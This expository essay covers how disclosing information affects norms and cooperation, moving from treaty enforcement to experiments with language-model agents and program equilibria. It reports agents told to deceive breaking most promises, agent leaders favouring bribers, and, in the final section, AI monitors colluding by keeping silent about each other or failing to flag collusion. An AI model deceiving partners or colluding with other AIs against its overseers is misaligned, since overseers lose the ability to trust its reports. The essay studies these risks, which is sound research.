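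Governments sometimes hide other countries' violations to protect a treaty. Carnegie and Carson, in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (2018), describe two ways publicity can weaken international rules. A country that learns that violations are common may expect less damage to its reputation from joining in. This is Popitz's argument applied to states. A country may also break a rule to defend itself against a particular violator, for example by building nuclear weapons because a neighbour has them. A single violation can be enough to cause this second reaction.

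Suppose a government wants as few countries as possible to have nuclear weapons and discovers that one country is secretly building them. If it publishes the evidence, international pressure will stop the programme with probability r. If the pressure fails, n neighbours will arm themselves too. On average, publication leads to (1 − r)(1 + n) new nuclear powers. If the government stays silent, only the original violator gets the weapons. Publication is better if

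r > n/(n + 1)

If one neighbour would follow, the chance of stopping the programme must exceed 50%, rising to 75% if three would. This calculation assumes that the secret will hold and that private pressure would not work. It also ignores the danger to neighbours who don't know they need to defend themselves.

Using declassified US documents, Carnegie and Carson found that American leaders followed a similar logic. They hid evidence of other countries' nuclear programmes when they thought the programmes were irreversible and would lead more countries to break the rules. Otherwise, they shared what they knew to reassure other governments and organize punishment. These case studies are evidence of what the leaders believed, but they can't show how many countries would have sought nuclear weapons if the United States had published everything.

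Carnegie and Carson warn that frequent concealment can make members doubt that anyone is enforcing the treaty. Suppose one member in ten is secretly violating it. If the enforcer detects and reveals every violation, any country it hasn't accused is complying. If it hides half of them, an unaccused country has about a 5% chance of being a violator. Members who know about this policy can't take the lack of an accusation as proof that they are safe.

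### Who bears the cost of concealment

Hiding violations also protects the people who commit them. Opp contrasts fare dodging with the sexual abuse of children by clergy. Learning that many passengers don't pay may encourage others to stop paying. But the revelations of widespread abuse around 2010 strengthened the norm against it and led to more punishment, while earlier ignorance had prolonged the victims' suffering. Opp suggests that the effect depends on how useful people think the norm is. News of frequent violations can remind them what the norm is for, and when the harm is serious, this may outweigh any temptation to imitate. Opp offers these cases as illustrations and doesn't measure the change in either norm.

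Hefendehl likewise finds Popitz's argument plausible for tax evasion, undeclared work, shoplifting and fare dodging, but not for sexual offences. Reporting a sexual offender can prevent further crimes, for instance because the offender then gets therapy.

Ignorance of how often people break the rules can also lead inspectors to check too little. *Does ignorance promote norm compliance?* (Groeber and Rauhut, 2009) models inspectors who earn a reward for each violation they detect. Suppose tram inspectors earn €6 for each cheat they catch, and each extra check takes effort they value at €0.60. If they believe that 5% of passengers cheat, an extra check earns an average of €0.30 and isn't worthwhile. If they know the true rate is 20%, it earns €1.20, so they check more and deter some of the cheats. In the model, more suspicious inspectors always reduce violations. Groeber and Rauhut conclude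 that ignorance seems to help when members of a group enforce a norm themselves, but does harm when paid outsiders enforce it.

A tram company that underestimates cheating also has less reason to repair its ticket machines or reconsider its fares. Other rules may be better dropped. Groeber and Rauhut describe research on norms that most people privately reject but publicly follow, because each assumes that the others approve. People may punish violators to prove their own sincerity, which puts more pressure on everyone else. Rauhut gives the Kinsey report on sexual behaviour as an example of disclosure that changed both conduct and norms. Popitz's mechanism could explain why such a norm weakens without showing that the change is bad.

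Publishing how common violations are is also much less drastic than exposing every violator. According to Hefendehl, the United States has surveyed the public about crime, including unreported crime, since 1973, and England and Wales have done so since 1981. Norms against theft and violence have survived. This suggests that many norms can withstand considerable publicity about how often people break them, though it doesn't refute Popitz, whose claim was about full exposure.

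Victims and witnesses can also report violations confidentially to someone with the power to act. Ethics & International Affairs' *Spring 2021 (35.1) Review* (2021) describes a later book by Carnegie and Carson that draws on interviews and data from 106 international organizations. They argue that organizations punish violators better when they can protect sensitive intelligence and business information. The enforcer gets the evidence without every other member learning how common cheating is, but outsiders also have a harder time noticing when the enforcer does nothing.

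## Experiments in which AI agents are told more about each other

Researchers can control what an AI agent knows about other agents far more precisely than they can control what the firms and governments described so far know about each other. They write the rules of a game and some facts about the other players into the agent's instructions, then rerun the game with one fact added or removed. The agents in these experiments are large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text. Usually, copies of the same model play each other.

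An agent that learns something may change its behaviour because the change now benefits it, as equilibrium theory assumes, or because of a habit the model acquired in training. If the agent still makes the change when it can't benefit from it, habit is the better explanation.

### Other agents' values and costs

In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) tested ten models in three kinds of market and told every agent to maximize its own gains. In the auctions, three buyers and three sellers each wanted to trade one unit, and they named their prices at the same time. The rules paired the highest bid with the lowest asking price, the second-highest with the second-lowest, and so on. A pair traded at the midpoint of its two prices if the bid was at least the asking price. In another game, two agents exchanged up to eight messages to negotiate a swap of two goods.

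Each agent knew what the goods were worth to it. In one version, it also learned how the others' values or costs ranked, and in another it learned the exact figures. The table shows the agents' combined gains as a percentage of the maximum:

| Market | Model | Rankings only | Exact figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auction | Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |
| Auction | Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Auction | GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
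| Auction | Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |
| Swap | GPT-5.1 | 97.2% | 88.4% |
| Swap | GPT-6 Sol | 97.7% | 90.8% |
| Swap | GPT-6 Luna | 68.9% | 79.0% |
| Swap | Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1% | 85.6% |

In the auctions, telling agents each other's exact costs and values led sellers to ask for more in all ten models and buyers to offer less in nine. Suppose a seller's cost is 20 and a buyer's value is 80. If neither knows the other's figure, the seller may ask 35 and the buyer offer 65, and they trade at 50. If both know, the seller may ask 70 and the buyer offer 30, so they don't trade and miss a combined gain of 60.

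Equilibrium theory allows this failure but doesn't predict it. If both agents know the figures, naming the same price anywhere from 20 to 80 is an equilibrium. So is a seller asking 80 while the buyer offers 20, because neither can make the trade happen without giving up all of the gain. The models differ in how well they settle on a price that works for both sides. All six pairings of four different models also did worse with exact figures, by 4.9 to 14.6 percentage points, so the problem isn't limited to copies of one model.

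The losses in the swaps have a simpler cause. An agent that knows the other's exact values can push for a better deal for itself, even if that deal lowers the total gain. Suppose A has two apples and B has two pears. A values an apple at 1 and a pear at 3, while B values an apple at 3 and a pear at 1. If they swap everything, each gains 4. If A instead gets both pears for one apple, A gains 5 and B gains 1, so the total falls from 8 to 6. B still gains from this deal, but A can be sure of that only if it knows how much B values each fruit. In one of the study's markets, two copies of Claude Sonnet 5 swapped two for two when they knew each other's rankings, and one for two when they knew the exact values.

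GPT-6 Sol made this kind of demand more often with exact values. In markets where the second agent had more room to make such demands, their frequency rose from 0.63 to 1.5 per negotiation. The second agent's gain rose by 11.1% of the maximum total, while the first agent's fell by 22.5%. We would expect this of agents that pursue only their own gains. Claude Sonnet 5 benefited on average because exact values also helped it find better trades. Erdogan and colleagues designed their markets to leave room for greedy demands, so the losses may be smaller elsewhere.

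Exact values were more useful when good trades were harder to find. With ten goods instead of two, exact values raised the combined gains of nine models and left GPT-6 Sol's almost unchanged. GPT-5.1's rose from 63.8% to 80.4%. In another test, agents negotiating directly did better with rankings than with exact values, but in the same markets a mediator that knew all the values and aimed to maximize total gains came close to the maximum. As with the Danish farmers' bids, the information helped whoever computed the deal but did harm when the other side had it.

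In the third game, a buyer and a seller bargained over one price. When they were limited to two messages, one agent made an offer and the other could only accept or refuse it. Theory predicts that the agent making the offer will take almost all the gain if both know the exact figures. GPT-5.1 did so, with sellers who made the offer getting 97.3% of the gain, compared with 68.8% when they knew only that a deal was possible.

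Theory predicts the same result with six messages, because the agent that starts also makes the last offer. Grok 4.7 sellers that started still got 98.7% of the gain, but Claude Opus 5.5 agents divided it fairly evenly. Both models faced the same incentives, so the difference comes from how each model tends to bargain.

### Longer records of past play

In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had seven openly available models play four repeated games for up to 500 rounds. They told the agents that each round had a 99% chance of being followed by another and asked them to maximize their long-term rewards. They varied how many past rounds the agents could see, from none to 80.

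In 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, agents cooperated less when they could see more. In the other ten, cooperation stayed at 95% or higher. The table gives four examples. In a public goods game, players decide whether to pay into a pool that benefits everyone, and in a trust game, investors depend on others to return some of their money.

| Game and model | No history | Last 2 rounds | Last 80 rounds |
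|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B | 47.4% | 92.1% | 20.6% |
| Public goods, Llama 4 Scout | 3.8% | 82.6% | 45.8% |
| Public goods, Llama 3.3 70B | 2.9% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Trust game, Gemma 3 12B | 1.4% | 51.2% | 9.5% |

The rise from the first column to the second fits equilibrium theory, because agents that can't see past moves can't reward or punish them. The later fall doesn't fit the theory, because every equilibrium possible with two visible rounds is still possible with 80. If everyone else reacts only to the last two rounds, an agent loses nothing by doing the same.

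Liu and colleagues tested whether the agents were struggling with long instructions or reacting to what the record contained. In the trust game, they kept 80 rounds visible but replaced the oldest 78 with invented rounds in which everyone had cooperated. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models and fell again as the researchers restored more of the real history, so the agents were reacting to old defections rather than to the length of the text.

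Removing the step in which agents write out their reasoning before choosing usually weakened the effect of a long history. In the most extreme case, Llama 3.3 70B cooperated 6.9% of the time with written reasoning and 100% without it. Agents often listed past defections in their reasoning, which may have made retaliation easier to justify.

In a further test, Mistral 7B was trained on examples of reasoning about long-term benefits, taken only from the public goods game. With 80 visible rounds, its cooperation rose from 50% to nearly 100% in that game and from 35% to 100% in the trust game. But 98% of the examples ended in cooperation, so the training may partly have taught the model to cooperate regardless of the reasoning.

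In a later paper, *Coopshift*, the same group (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) looked for the origin of this tendency by comparing versions of seven small models at three stages of training. Extending the visible history from two rounds to 40 reduced cooperation by about 1 percentage point in models trained only to predict text, by 8 points after training on examples of good answers, and by 11 points after further training on preferences or rewards.

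In another experiment, models made a single decision in a public goods game after seeing invented histories. When told that this was the final round, they contributed 73.7% of the time, even though keeping the money always pays more in a final round. When promised a 99% chance of another round, they contributed 73.2% of the time. Showing them real records of past play reduced contributions even in a declared final round, although the effect varied widely between models. This is strong evidence of habit, at least in small models. In a different game about sharing a limited resource, however, the prospect of future rounds increased restraint by 15 points.

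*CoopEval* (2026) reports that giving models a record of how their partner had treated others sustained much less cooperation than repeated play with the same partner. Models cooperated less with agents that had cooperated in the previous round than with agents that had no record, even though reputations are meant to reward cooperation.

Seeing each other's progress can make agents compete even when they lose nothing by helping. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) told groups of ten agents to maximize the group's revenue by passing each other information for free. OpenAI's o3 completed only 17% of the tasks it could have. Hiding how many tasks the others had finished made some models treat the work less like a contest, but it deprived other models of useful information about the group's progress.

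### Rivals' prices

Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied agents selling identical goods, a setting in which competition should push prices down to about cost. Agents that read the full history, including their rival's prices, before setting a new price each period kept prices high, but those that worked from summaries of their own profits and revised their pricing only every 25 or 50 periods moved toward competitive prices.

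This is consistent with Stigler's argument that cartels need to see their members' prices. But the two groups also differed in how often and in what form they chose prices, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of seeing a rival's prices.

### Promises and excuses

Agents can use messages to say what they intend to do or why they cheated. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) had copies of Gemma 3 12B play a prisoner's dilemma in which 10% of moves were randomly reversed, so an agent couldn't tell whether its partner had meant to cheat. Without messages, agents with ordinary instructions returned to cooperation after 9% of rounds in which both had cheated. This rose to 22% when they could send messages, because they could explain accidents and announce their next move. Messages also increased cooperation in Evdokimov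 and Rahman's experiment with people.

Agents instructed to deceive broke 84% of their promises to cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma, their partners could respond by cheating too, but in a four-player public goods game, the others couldn't exclude a deceptive agent from the benefits. When one deceptive agent played with three agents instructed to be kind, messages raised its payoff from 3.76 to 7.13 per round and lowered each kind agent's payoff from 2.14 to 1.38.

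The difference fits the incentives in each game, since lying is more profitable when victims can't withdraw cooperation from the liar alone. But the researchers had told these agents to deceive, so the experiment can't show how often agents would lie without being told to.

### Reacting late

In *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays* (Nishimoto, Asatani and Sakata, 2026), two copies of either GPT-5-mini or Claude Sonnet 4 played a prisoner's dilemma for 60 seconds and could change their choices every second. Each change took effect, and became visible to the other agent, only after a delay of up to 20 seconds.

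Mutual cooperation fell when the delay was 5 or 10 seconds and partly recovered at 15 or 20 seconds. Nishimoto and colleagues attribute the fall to the time an agent had to profit from cheating before its partner retaliated. One agent took its partner's slow response as a sign of patience and cheated again. Longer delays made cheating even more tempting, but each round of retaliation took so long that there were fewer rounds. A simple simulated player that usually copied its partner's last move, and otherwise cheated more often as the delay grew, produced a similar pattern.

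The fall fits equilibrium theory, as in Hugo and Ines's cartel, where slow detection made undercutting more profitable. The cause of the recovery is less certain. It can't be the averaging out of noise, as in the theory of delayed reports, because the agents saw each other's moves accurately. The game may have been too short for long cycles of retaliation. The agents also saw only the last 15 seconds of history, so with a 20-second delay, they retaliated after the original offence had disappeared from view. There were only ten trials for each delay, and every agent was assigned the same unusually agreeable personality.

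### Visible bribes

Baltaji and Varshney (2026), in *When Transparency Backfires*, adapted the bribery game that Muthukrishna and colleagues had used with people. They ran 4,320 games with groups of five agents, all copies of either GPT-5.6 Luna or Claude Haiku 5.5. As in the human version, members could pay into a shared pool or bribe a leader who could fine them. Unlike the human version, this one let agents pay each other, kept the same leader for all 15 rounds, and allowed the leader to accept a bribe and still fine the agent that paid it.

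In some games, the researchers replaced one member with a simple program that never contributed and offered the leader one point every round. They also varied whether everyone could see past contributions, offers to the leader, the leader's responses and fines. The table shows how this disclosure changed the group's total earnings. Asterisks mark statistically significant changes.

| Leader's instructions | GPT-5.6 Luna, ordinary group | GPT-5.6 Luna, with bribing free rider | Claude Haiku 5.5, ordinary group | Claude Haiku 5.5, with bribing free rider |
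|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximize own earnings | −7.3%* | −15.2%* | +3.7% | −4.5%* |
| Maximize own and group earnings | −1.5% | −12.4%* | +0.8% | −6.1%* |
| Put group earnings first | −2.0% | −3.5% | +9.1%* | −8.6%* |

With the free rider present, disclosure significantly reduced earnings in five of the six conditions. Without the free rider, disclosure significantly hurt groups in one condition and significantly helped them in another, where Claude Haiku 5.5 leaders put the group first and members contributed 44% more. In a separate set of games where nobody could pay the leader, average earnings in GPT-5.6 Luna groups were 1% to 6% higher with disclosure, but the paper doesn't test these differences for significance.

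The two models seem to have reacted badly for different reasons. GPT-5.6 Luna leaders were lenient toward agents that bribed them. In ordinary groups without disclosure, leaders who cared only about their own earnings fined free riders an average of 7.7 points if the free riders had offered no bribe and 1.8 points if they had. Leaders instructed to put the group first showed a similar bias. When the free rider was present, disclosure showed the other members that bribery worked, and their own offers rose at least ninefold, though from almost nothing.

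Claude Haiku 5.5 members rarely offered bribes, and their leaders often fined the free rider. Under two of the three kinds of leader, members still contributed less once they could see that someone contributed nothing, like the tram passengers who stop paying when they learn how many others cheat.

The lenient leaders' behaviour looks more like a habit of returning favours than self-interest. With disclosure and the free rider present, GPT-5.6 Luna members that offered a bribe but were still fined raised their contributions by about 5 points in the next round. The increase earned the leader between 1.5 and 3.5 points, depending on how much the pool returned, and the leader could also keep the bribe.

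Full disclosure did not cause this harm in the human experiment, but its leaders changed every round and there were other differences, so we can't attribute the contrast to AI alone. The new experiment also disclosed the members' and the leader's conduct together, so we can't tell which disclosure caused the harm.

### The family a model belongs to

In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) changed only what agents knew about each other's origins. They formed groups of 9 to 25 agents from up to five families of openly available models, such as Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen. In one task, the group had to elect a leader with at least three-quarters of the votes. In another, agents voted to remove members one at a time until only a few were left. The group succeeded or failed together, and no agent gained by favouring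 its own family.

Agents split into factions by family name in all 24 experiments where they could see the names and in none of the 12 where they couldn't. Groups with accurate names needed 30% more rounds and 55% more text on average, and their success rate fell from 96% to 81%. In a group of nine with three agents from each family, a leader needed seven votes, so two united families still needed a vote from the third.

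The researchers then gave agents the wrong family names, and the factions matched the false names rather than the real models. Factions also formed around meaningless colours, much as people favour members of arbitrary groups in psychology experiments. Agents answered difficult science questions less accurately when they could see family names.

Splitting into factions helped none of the agents, so incentives can't explain it. The result is good evidence that they split out of habit, although it comes from fairly small models. It also suggests an easy remedy, which is for whoever runs the group to record which model is which without showing the agents.

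### How similar a partner is

Information about a partner's identity can also make cooperation possible. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine models how similar their partner was to them, from 0% to 100%, before a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Without this information, every model except the older GPT-4o almost always cheated. With it, six of the nine never cooperated at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation at scores between 60% and 80%.

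In ordinary equilibrium theory, the score should make no difference, because cheating always pays more in a single round. Kundu and colleagues therefore propose a "similarity equilibrium", in which an agent expects that if it changes its plan, its partner will make the same change with probability b. With Ada and Ben's monthly payoffs, both get 15 if they cooperate. If Ada considers cheating, she expects 20 if Ben keeps cooperating and 2 if he switches too. Cooperation is a similarity equilibrium if

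15 ≥ 20(1 − b) + 2b

This holds if b is at least 0.28. If b is 0, the definition is the same as for an ordinary equilibrium.

Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound. Evidential decision theorists think Ada should treat her choice as evidence of what Ben will do, but causal decision theorists think she should ignore the connection because her choice doesn't affect his. The evidential argument is stronger for two copies of one program than for two people.

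Many of the models' written explanations treated the score as the chance that the partner would make the same choice. GPT-5.4 mini reasoned that its partner decided separately, and it cheated even at a score of 100%. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, but never at 100%. The similarity equilibrium can't explain this drop, because a higher b always makes cooperation easier to sustain.

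Some models also cooperated without good evidence that their partner was like them. Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 and Qwen 3.5 did so even when told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. Gemini and Claude responded to scores that were random noise. A partner that intended to cheat might therefore exploit such models just by claiming to be like them.

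## What would change if AI agents could read each other's code

Under source transparency, each agent can read the program that decides for the other before either acts. This makes it harder for an agent to lie about how similar it is to its partner. It also lets agents make promises that people can't, because one agent's conduct can depend on the text of the other's program. But reading code may also expose secrets that some cooperation depends on.

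### Programs that cooperate with their own copies

Suppose Ada and Ben's partnership lasts only one month, so neither can punish cheating later. Each earns more by cheating, whatever the other does, so both cheat and get 2. Now suppose each submits a program that decides for them and can read the other program's code. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) proposed a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and otherwise cheats.

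If both submit this program, each gets 15. If Ben submits anything else, Ada's program cheats and he gets at most 2. Neither gains by switching, so this is a program equilibrium, an equilibrium in the choice of programs that read each other before acting. Two programs that always cheat are also an equilibrium, so reading code makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

Tennenholtz extended the idea to every game with a finite number of players and actions. Let vᵢ be the most that player i can get when the others do all they can to hold that player's payoff down:

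vᵢ = min (over the others' strategies) of max (over i's own strategies) of uᵢ

Programs can sustain any payoffs that the players could reach by choosing their actions independently, as long as each player i gets at least vᵢ. Economists call this kind of result a folk theorem. With two players, vᵢ is also the highest payoff that player i can guarantee alone.

In Jun and Karin's bay, a boat does best to yield when the other presses, and it then gets 2, so 2 is the most either can guarantee. If both submit a program that yields to its own copy and presses against anything else, each gets 6, which is more than the 5.25 they can get from private recommendations. Jun would still prefer to press while Karin yields, but he would have to change his program to do that, and her program would then press.

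Independent choices aren't always enough. Suppose two agents want the same prize. If only one fights for it, that agent gets 10 and the other gets nothing. If both fight, each gets 2, and if neither fights, both get nothing. Programs that choose independently can give each agent at most 3.125, by each fighting five-eighths of the time.

*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) shows how two agents can instead get 5 each through a lottery they control jointly. For example, each secretly picks 1 or 2. One agent fights alone if the numbers match, and the other does if they differ. Either agent can make the odds even by picking at random, whatever the other picks.

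### Cooperating with programs that aren't identical

Tennenholtz's program is fragile because two people who write slightly different versions of it will end up cheating each other, as *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) points out.

In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) proposed a sturdier program. With a small probability, say 5%, it cooperates outright. Otherwise, it runs the other program and copies how that program would treat it. When two such programs meet, each runs the other, which runs the first again, and so on. After 19 runs on average, one of them cooperates outright and all the earlier runs copy it, so both programs cooperate. A program that always cheated against this program would get 20 only 5% of the time and 2 otherwise, for an average of 2.9, compared with 15 from cooperating.

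With three or more players, each run would start at least two more, and the process might never end. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which makes them stop at the same depth. They also prove that without shared random numbers, programs that work by running each other can't reach every outcome in Tennenholtz's theorem.

Another kind of program cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Two copies of such a program will cooperate if they search through long enough proofs, even though each copy's choice depends on the other's. If there is a short enough proof that they cooperate, both will find it and cooperate. A theorem by the logician Martin Löb implies that a statement has a proof if finding one would make the statement true in this way. This method works even if the programs' texts differ,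 but Cooper and colleagues warn that it may be impossible to prove anything useful about a large neural network.

### How much agents need to know

In practice, an agent might know only which company made its partner, or how the partner behaved in a few tests. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studied such partial transparency in a prisoner's dilemma. Each player got 2 if both cooperated and 0 if both cheated. If only one cheated, that player got 3 and the other got −1.

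The players chose from eight programs. Each program received a list of probabilities for which of the eight it was facing. It cooperated if the total probability of the opponents it was meant to cooperate with reached a minimum, which the researchers called the program's caution. They measured transparency as the average share of the initial uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the probabilities removed. One set of probabilities tended to make programs that behaved alike hard to tell apart, and the other did the same for programs with similar code.

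The table shows the lowest transparency at which full cooperation was an equilibrium:

| Caution | Information about behaviour | Information about code |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 14% | 7% |
| 60% | 29% | 20% |
| 70% | 44% | 37% |
| 80% | 48% | 57% |
| 90% | 66% | 79% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

Identifying one of eight equally likely programs takes three yes-or-no answers, so the 48% threshold equals a little under one and a half answers. Duclaux and colleagues also simulated populations in which programs with higher payoffs spread. Every population at or above the threshold reached full cooperation, and none below it did. Universal cheating remained an equilibrium at every level of transparency.

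These thresholds may not apply elsewhere. The researchers tested only one set of payoffs, and a larger gain from cheating could change the results. An equilibrium among eight programs means only that none of those eight would do better, and a real opponent could write a different program. When the researchers added two programs designed to cheat particular opponents, the share of populations that reached full cooperation under full transparency fell from 100% to 97.5%.

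The single threshold also depends on an unproven assumption about how long certain proofs in logic must be. Under the opposite assumption, cautious programs can also cooperate at some low levels of transparency, but not at the levels just above them. Language models also differ from the programs in this result, which are short and follow a fixed rule.

Duclaux and colleagues also prove a more general result. Suppose each player can always replace its program with one that looks the same to the other player but acts differently. Then, if neither player randomizes between programs, reading code adds no new equilibrium outcomes. Information about a program therefore matters only if it reveals how the program will act. Testing an agent on sample tasks achieves little if the agent can tell the tests from the real task.

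### When the news is already out

These papers don't study insurance pools, delayed reports or debt that people use as money. The claims below about these topics are inferences from the theorems and from the examples of Clara, Erin and others.

Suppose both farmers know that Clara will harvest 100 sacks and Dan will harvest 36. Clara can secure 100 by keeping her harvest, so the folk theorem rules out any outcome that gives her less, and no pair of programs can restore the pool. But before the forecast, each farmer alone can secure only the equivalent of 64 sacks. Two programs that split the combined harvest equally can give each of them 68, provided that neither farmer can replace their program after seeing the forecast.

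Private information has a similar effect. *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (Forges, 2013) shows that when players commit after learning something privately, each must expect at least the payoff they could guarantee themselves given what they know.

Binding programs could still help the farmers by enforcing agreements, as a court would. If the farmers submitted new programs each year before getting any news about the harvest, they could pool fully no matter how impatient they were.

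Programs could do more for the three countries with pollution benefits of 1, 2 and 3, which formed no treaty once they knew their benefits. Suppose the countries submit programs that cut 4, 6 and 6 units if all three programs are the agreed ones, and otherwise cut only what each country would cut by itself:

| | Benefit of 1 | Benefit of 2 | Benefit of 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed programs | 8 | 14 | 30 | 52 |
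| No treaty | 5.5 | 10 | 13.5 | 29 |

All three countries prefer the agreed programs, even though they know their benefits. Governments would struggle to make this threat believable, but a binding program would carry it out. Dan can't use this remedy, because he can't take away anything Clara needs.

### What cheap inspection would expose

Reading a partner's code is different from examining its assets, but agents that could do one cheaply could probably do the other. Farid buys Erin's debt without examining her mortgages only if the price is no more than 50 + c/q. Here, c is the cost of an examination and q is the chance of the bad outcome. The table shows how much cash Erin can raise without an examination:

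| Cost of an examination | 2% chance of the bad outcome | 10% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 99 | 65 |
| 0.5 | 75 | 55 |
| 0.1 | 55 | 51 |
| 0 | 50 | 50 |

When examination is free, buyers examine all debt that isn't completely safe. Erin can still sell her promise of 100, but she gets 100 if the mortgages are good and 50 if they are bad. With a 2% chance that they are bad, she still raises 99 on average, but she can no longer count on that amount.

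Investors who could examine every bank would also know which ones were weak, whatever grades a regulator gave them. In the example with 40 strong banks and 60 weak ones, the number of banks able to raise the cash they needed would then fall from 60 to 40.

Inspection could also weaken a norm. If every passenger's agent could read all the others' code, the number of cheats on the first tram line would rise from 20 to 80. The tram company could prevent this if it could also read the agents' code and refuse passengers whose agents wouldn't pay.

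### Proving that an agent hasn't looked

Reading code can also help preserve ignorance, because it lets an agent prove that it doesn't know something. Before taking Erin's debt from Farid, Gita could read his agent's program and records to confirm that it never examined the mortgages. Marek could similarly check that Lena's program leaves the envelope closed.

The same check could protect delayed reports. Ada and Ben gain from receiving their reports in pairs only if their agents can commit to not reading January's report early. Each agent could read the other's code to check that it won't open the reports until both months are over, but this works only if the owners can't change the code or pass on the news some other way.

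If the programs also decide how hard each partner works, Ada and Ben may not need the reports. Each program can check that the other will do its share, so the partners get the full 15 without false alarms. The reports still matter if a partner can do less work without changing anything the other can read. Duclaux and colleagues' general result implies that reading code wouldn't deter that kind of cheating.

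### Secrets that a readable program must keep

If Jun's and Karin's agents could read each other's private recommendations, they would be no better off than after a public announcement. This wouldn't matter in their bay, because programs that react to each other can get them 6 without keeping the recommendations private. Some other kinds of cooperation need secrets even among agents that can read each other's code.

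In the contest for the prize, an agent that could see the other's number before choosing its own would always win the lottery. To prevent this, Kalai and colleagues suggest sealed envelopes or a cryptographic equivalent. For example, an agent can publish a large number that is the product of either two or three primes, and nobody else can tell which until the agent reveals the factors.

Some punishments also rely on secrecy. In one of Kalai and colleagues' games, a player can hold a cheat to a payoff of 2 by choosing at random between two styles. A cheat that could read the choice in advance would get 3.

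In Cooper and colleagues' model, each program can read the others' code but not any private random numbers they use. The model therefore doesn't fit an agent whose whole memory others can read. Such an agent also couldn't keep secret the cryptographic keys that let players replace a mediator, or the password that protected one partner's share of a joint business.

Secret tests would fail too. If Robinson could read the owner's instructions to Friday, he would have no reason to check Friday's work.

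### Disclosing information only to a suitable partner

An agent may want to reveal one fact without exposing everything else. In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, Di Giovanni and Clifton (2023) consider programs that reveal private information only if the other side's program will use it as agreed. They illustrate the problem with a war, and the version below uses invented figures.

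Two countries dispute a territory worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 10. The defender wins 70% of the time if its army is strong and 30% if it is weak, so fighting is worth 60 on average to a strong defender and 20 to a weak one. Its rival thinks there is a 20% chance that the army is strong. Offering 60 would always secure peace and leave the rival with 40. Offering 20 would leave it with 80 if the army is weak, but lead to a war worth 20 to it on average if the army is strong, for an overall average of 68. The rival therefore offers 20, and a strong defender fights.

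Inspectors could prove that the defender's army is strong, but they would also discover a weak point. Suppose the rival would then launch a surprise attack that cost the defender 30. Even if the rival raised its offer to 60, the defender would be left with only 30, so it refuses the inspection.

A conditional program solves this by admitting inspectors only if the rival's program will offer a strong defender 70 and won't attack. A strong defender then gets 70 instead of 60, and the rival gets 30 instead of 20.

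Di Giovanni and Clifton prove that such programs can sustain any feasible outcome in which each player, whatever they privately know, expects at least what they could get if the others punished them while keeping their own information hidden. Forges's theorem, which covers the case without conditional disclosure, also requires that no player could gain by lying about what they know.

Disclosure solves the problems caused by private information, but it doesn't restore insurance that early news has removed. If Clara's agent could prove to the insurer what her private forecast was, she would be better off, but she would be even better off if she committed to the insurance before seeing the forecast.

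Di Giovanni and Clifton warn that sharing source code may give away private information. To prevent this, an agent could keep its private facts in a separate module and show only the code that makes decisions. Alternatively, both agents could place copies of themselves in a secure box, where the copies would read each other fully but report only their decisions and any information they had agreed to disclose. If a copy tried to send out anything else, the box would delete everything inside it.

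Each agent must also prove that it will run the code it has shown. Di Giovanni and Clifton wrote in 2023 that neither human institutions nor AI systems had the transparency and commitment power their theory requires. They also doubted that neural networks trained by different developers would understand each other's commitments unless the developers planned for this.

### Cooperation against people

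Some of the cooperation that inspection would destroy is harmful. In the Kumatori ring, taxpayers would benefit if the builders could see the winner's secret bid and undercut it. But agents that could read each other's code before bidding might be able to sustain the ring without keeping that bid secret.

Suppose again that a job costs any builder 60 and the buyer will pay at most 100. The chosen winner's program could bid 100 if the other builders' programs were the agreed ones, and 60 otherwise. A builder that submitted a different program could win only by bidding below 60, at a loss. The ring would earn 40 on the job, compared with 33.9 from the best secret bid in the earlier example. It also wouldn't have to threaten anyone with the loss of future contracts.

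Duclaux and colleagues are mainly concerned with collusion between AI systems that are supposed to check each other. If each system would gain by reporting the other, but both prefer that neither reports, they face a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating means staying silent. Their thresholds then mark how much the systems can learn about each other before collusion becomes possible. They suggest that designers may need to control this information.

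One way to do so would be to let human overseers read the agents' code without letting the agents read each other's. In one experiment that Baltaji and Varshney review, by Shi and others, agents colluded less when they could see less of their past interactions, which gives some support for limiting what agents see. In another, by Kaushik and others, AI overseers failed to flag collusion even though it took place in public channels, so an overseer who can see agents' dealings won't necessarily recognize collusion.
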